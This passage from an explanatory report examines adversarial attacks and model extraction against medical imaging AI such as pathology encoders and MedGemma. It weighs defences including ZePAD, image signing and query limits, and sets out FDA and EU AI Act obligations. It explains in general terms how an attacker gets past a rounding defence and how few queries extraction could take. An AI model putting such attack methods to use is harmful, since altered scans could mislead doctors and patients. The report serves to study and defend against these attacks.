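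Resistance to attacks can also improve as a side effect. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes further training for seven public pathology encoders, including UNI2-h, to make them less sensitive to differences in how laboratories stain and scan tissue. Afterwards, adversarial attacks did less damage to all seven encoders on nine of 16 datasets. The largest gain was on PCam, a collection of lymph-node image patches, where the loss in F1 from an attack shrank by 18.4 percentage points on average. F1 is a score that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

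On TCGA-uniform, a large tissue collection, the extra training lowered the F1 score of a simple classifier that compares each image with its nearest neighbours. The score fell for all seven encoders, by 6.6 points on average. Some models' confidence scores also became less reliable. With UNI2-h, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a small breast cancer dataset rose from 8.4 to 23.4 points. A model with a gap that large might report 95% confidence in answers that are right only 72% of the time, which could mislead a doctor even when nobody is attacking the system.

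In *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on radiology images and captions after altering between 5% and 30% of the pairs. Altering 5% or 10% could improve later performance on familiar kinds of data, but altering more reduced it.

### A security statement in the model card

A model card is a publisher's description of a model's training, performance and limits. Google's card for MedGemma 1 lists tests for child safety, harmful content, unfair treatment of social groups and general medical harms, but does not mention adversarial images or model copying. Google also warns in the card that MedGemma may be more sensitive to the wording of a request than Gemma 3, the general model it came from, so there is a precedent for publishing a known weakness.

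In a useful security statement, the publisher would list the attacks it tried, the perturbation budget, and the model's accuracy before and after the attacks. The publisher would also identify the earlier model the weights came from and explain how to report a new weakness. A company could use the statement to decide what to test before building on the model, though the statement would not stop an attack. It would reveal little to attackers, who can run the same tests on the weights themselves.

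### Private data and different starting weights

A company that builds on open models can make its product somewhat less like any surrogate by fine-tuning it on private data. The attacks by Bortsova and colleagues did less damage when the surrogate was trained on different images. Private data also makes extraction harder, because the attacker has to find suitable images elsewhere. Keeping the data private need not reduce accuracy, but it prevents outsiders from checking the training by repeating it.

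Different starting weights gave more protection on retinal images, but starting without ImageNet weights made the retinal model much less accurate when it had little training data. A company could choose a less popular public encoder instead, but an attacker can try the public encoders one after another.

### Hardening a public encoder after download

A company can also keep a popular encoder and fine-tune it on adversarial examples. Lei and colleagues proposed one such method, ZePAD, in February 2026. It combines three encoders, each with its own small classifier. The company fine-tunes two public encoders on altered images and trains the third on its own unaltered images.

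The system gives more weight to the classifiers that are more confident. If m is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class, its confidence value is

c = m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

and its share of the vote is c divided by the sum of the three values. Suppose an altered image leaves the two hardened networks 90% and 80% sure of their answers and the third only 50% sure. Their values are 2.99, 1.97 and 0.50, so they get 55%, 36% and 9% of the vote. The method relies on networks usually being more confident about images like those in their training, so that the third network has more influence on ordinary images and the hardened ones have more on attacked images.

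Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD on eleven encoders trained on small photographs. The attacker used a public encoder, did not know the task, and could change each pixel by up to 10 brightness levels. The table shows average accuracy.

| Images | Unaltered, without ZePAD | Unaltered, with ZePAD | Attacked, without ZePAD | Attacked, with ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 93.34% | 93.57% | 22.41% | 78.27% |
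| Similar photographs (STL10) | 82.63% | 82.51% | 52.03% | 73.13% |
| Animals | 88.52% | 98.14% | 54.22% | 88.46% |
| Road signs | 79.18% | 94.51% | 17.22% | 74.93% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.09% | 73.41% | 33.15% | 62.48% |
| House numbers | 66.41% | 94.59% | 13.11% | 86.97% |

The paper calls this a "zero-sacrifice" defence, but the comparison favours ZePAD because it has three encoders and the undefended system has one. A further test on animal pictures separates the effect of extra encoders from that of adversarial fine-tuning. A single undefended encoder was 85.01% accurate on unaltered images and 35.46% under attack. Three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning reached 90.84% and 59.40%, and the full method reached 91.66% and 74.71%. Adversarial fine-tuning added about 15 points under attack, while most of the gain on unaltered images came from using more encoders. Without the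 encoder trained on unaltered images, accuracy on such images was 84.51%, slightly below the undefended system. The confidence formula made little difference. On CIFAR10, accuracy under attack was 77.74% with the formula and 75.84% with a plain average of the three answers.

Some encoders lost accuracy, including one that lost 3.83 points on unaltered CIFAR10 images. The protection also weakened when the company hardened the encoders on one kind of image and used them on another. With encoders hardened on CIFAR10, accuracy on attacked house numbers was 59.47% instead of 86.97%. Larger changes to the images were also more damaging. Raising the limit from 10 to 16 levels lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 from 79.46% to 57.75% for five of the encoders. The UCLA team's pattern for pathology encoders used 20 levels.

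ZePAD's improvement on earlier defences is harder to judge. The paper's introduction reports that Gen-AF, the best earlier defence, cut accuracy on unaltered images from 81.99% to 68.69%. But the paper's results for the same encoder and images show 66.14% accuracy for the undefended system, which would mean Gen-AF did not reduce accuracy.

ZePAD took about 32% longer to process images and more than doubled the memory needed, from 67 to 157 megabytes. Those figures are for small networks. A hospital using an encoder the size of UNI2-h would have to fine-tune and run two large networks and train a third. Lei and colleagues did not test ZePAD on medical images, so a company would have to test for itself whether it protects a medical encoder.

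### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can seem to work merely because the attack used to test it did not take it into account. For example, the three-pixel classifier from the start of the report computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and correctly reports disease in the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.5). Suppose a hospital rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero. FGSM changes each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it leaves the image unchanged. A tester might wrongly conclude that rounding gives perfect protection.

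An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient. FGSM then produces (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), as before. Rounding does not change this image, and the classifier labels the patient healthy.

A proper test therefore takes place after the developer has added the defence, and uses a new attack designed to get past it. Hirano and colleagues did this when they computed new patterns against their retrained networks. The CW-EOT attack in the deepfake experiments similarly accounts for defences that rotate, shift or rescale the image. By Kerckhoffs's reasoning, a company that keeps its defence secret needs such tests too.

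In the harder of their two scenarios, Lei and colleagues gave the attacker both public encoders that the defender had chosen, and ZePAD still classified 80.05% of attacked CIFAR10 images correctly. But they describe no attack computed through the complete defended system, including all three trained networks and the vote. A former employee with a copy of the product could attempt one, so the published figures may overstate how well ZePAD would resist attack.

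### Input checks, image signing and query limits

Some defences try to detect an altered image before anyone acts on the result. ZePAD can flag an image when the hardened encoders are noticeably more confident than the ordinary one. On average, this check was right for 82.52% of CIFAR10 images but only 63.91% of house numbers. If a similar check were wrong about 17.5% of genuine scans, a hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day would get about 175 false alarms a day. An attacker who knows the rule can look for a perturbation that keeps the two confidence levels close.

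Image signing does not depend on recognising an attack. It builds on the hash, or file fingerprint, that Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing for every new image. The scanner also signs the hash with a secret key, so the AI software can check that the file came from that scanner and has not changed. Without the key, an intruder in the archive cannot create a valid signature for an altered image.

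A signature protects against both direct and transferred attacks if the image is altered after the scanner has signed it. It does not detect a patch on the lens or a change made inside a compromised scanner. Signing does not reduce diagnostic accuracy, but hospitals would need equipment that can sign images. Ordinary compression or removal of the patient's name would invalidate the signature, so the software would have to check the original file before doing any resizing. An insurer could ask for signed originals from a clinic's scanner, but would find this harder with skin photographs from an ordinary phone.

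Query limits mainly protect against model extraction. They also hinder attacks that search for a perturbation by trial and error, such as Koga and Takemoto's, which needed up to ten million queries. They do nothing against an attacker who prepares an image on a surrogate model and submits it once.

Extraction can need far fewer queries. Raj and colleagues copied a gallbladder classifier moderately well with 5,000 queries, which a clinic submitting 100 scans a day would reach in 50 days. If a product consists of UNI2-h and one linear layer and returns exact probabilities, 1,537 suitable queries could be enough to recover the layer. The same clinic would submit that many in just over two weeks of normal use. A query limit low enough to prevent this would stop ordinary work. Returning only the top answer makes copying harder, but doctors then lose the probability. Defences that alter the answers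 did not reliably stop copying in tests.

The table compares the measures.

| Measure | Direct attack | Transfer | Extraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publisher** | | | | |
| Gated release | Deters casual attackers | Deters casual attackers | Fewer people get useful starting weights | Shuts out some legitimate users |
| Staged release | Helps if testers find flaws in time | Same | Little effect | Delay |
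| Different version in the product | Attacker has no exact copy | Helps only if the versions differ a lot | Little effect | A second model to train; outside tests say less about the product |
| Robust training | Large gains in some tests | Probably helps | Little effect | About 7 points on TCGA-uniform in one test; sometimes misleading confidence |
| Security statement | Tells companies what to test | Same | Can warn about copying | The publisher's time |
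| **Deployer** | | | | |
| Private fine-tuning data | Little effect if the encoder stays frozen | Some protection | Suitable queries are harder to find | Outsiders cannot repeat the training |
| Different starting weights | Attacker has no exact copy | Strong in some tests, if the attacker guesses wrong | May make copying harder | Can be large with little data |
| Hardened public encoder | Untested against the complete ZePAD system | Large gains on everyday images | Little effect | More computing; up to 4 points for some encoders |
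| Input checks | Catch some attacks | Catch some attacks | Catch unusual queries | False alarms |
| Query limits | Little effect | No effect on a single prepared image | Slow it down | Can obstruct busy clinics |
| Image signing | Exposes changes made after signing | Same | None | New equipment and software |

### The FDA's rules

In the United States, these duties fall on the manufacturer that asks the FDA to clear or approve a device. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and give the FDA a list of the software components, including open-source ones. The section does not mention adversarial examples or model theft, or specify whether a model's weights belong on the list.

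The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* describes the evidence the agency expects, such as an analysis of likely threats and security test results. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that does not follow it has to satisfy the agency in some other way.

The FDA addressed AI more directly in draft guidance of 6 January 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft recommends how manufacturers should design and maintain devices with at least one AI function, and what they should submit for them. The threats it lists include model stealing and inputs crafted to deceive a model. The guidance is still a draft, and the FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, which it will publish if resources permit.

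None of this applies to a laboratory or company that only publishes a reference model and does not market it as a device.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has explicit rules on adversarial examples, but they do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, it also requires measures against adversarial examples, tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and "confidentiality attacks". The article does not name model theft, though confidentiality attacks may include it.

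Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation budget and no minimum accuracy under attack. The manufacturer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not expressly require a figure for attacked images. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised" third parties include a dishonest clinic that is allowed to send images to an insurer. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and hope that technical standards will clarify them.

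The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still preparing the others. A manufacturer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm Cobalt lists medical devices among the products with the later date.

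Medical devices might still escape these requirements. In a separate proposal of December 2025, the Commission sought to exempt them from the Act's high-risk rules while keeping the power to add requirements later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and the member states rejected this exemption when they agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026. But the December proposal, which also revises the EU's medical device rules, is still before Parliament. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the original text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

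Until Article 15 applies, manufacturers have to follow the cybersecurity requirements of the existing device rules. Non-binding official guidance explains these requirements (Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, 2022, *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*).

### Whether the EU rules bind the publisher

The duty in Article 15 falls on the provider, meaning whoever puts the high-risk system on the market under their own name. A company that sells a diagnostic device built on MedGemma must therefore protect the device, even against a weakness already present in the published encoder. Google would have this duty only if it sold such a device itself, and its terms prohibit uses that could make Google the manufacturer.

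Article 55 of the Act imposes security duties on publishers only for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with four billion parameters, like MedGemma 1.5, would therefore have to train on about 400 trillion fragments to reach the threshold, far more than any known model of its size has used.

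Article 25 may affect publishers indirectly. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the maker needs. Components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The licences for MedGemma and UNI2-h restrict use, so they may not qualify as free and open-source. If they do not, a device maker could have grounds to ask the publisher which attacks it has tested.
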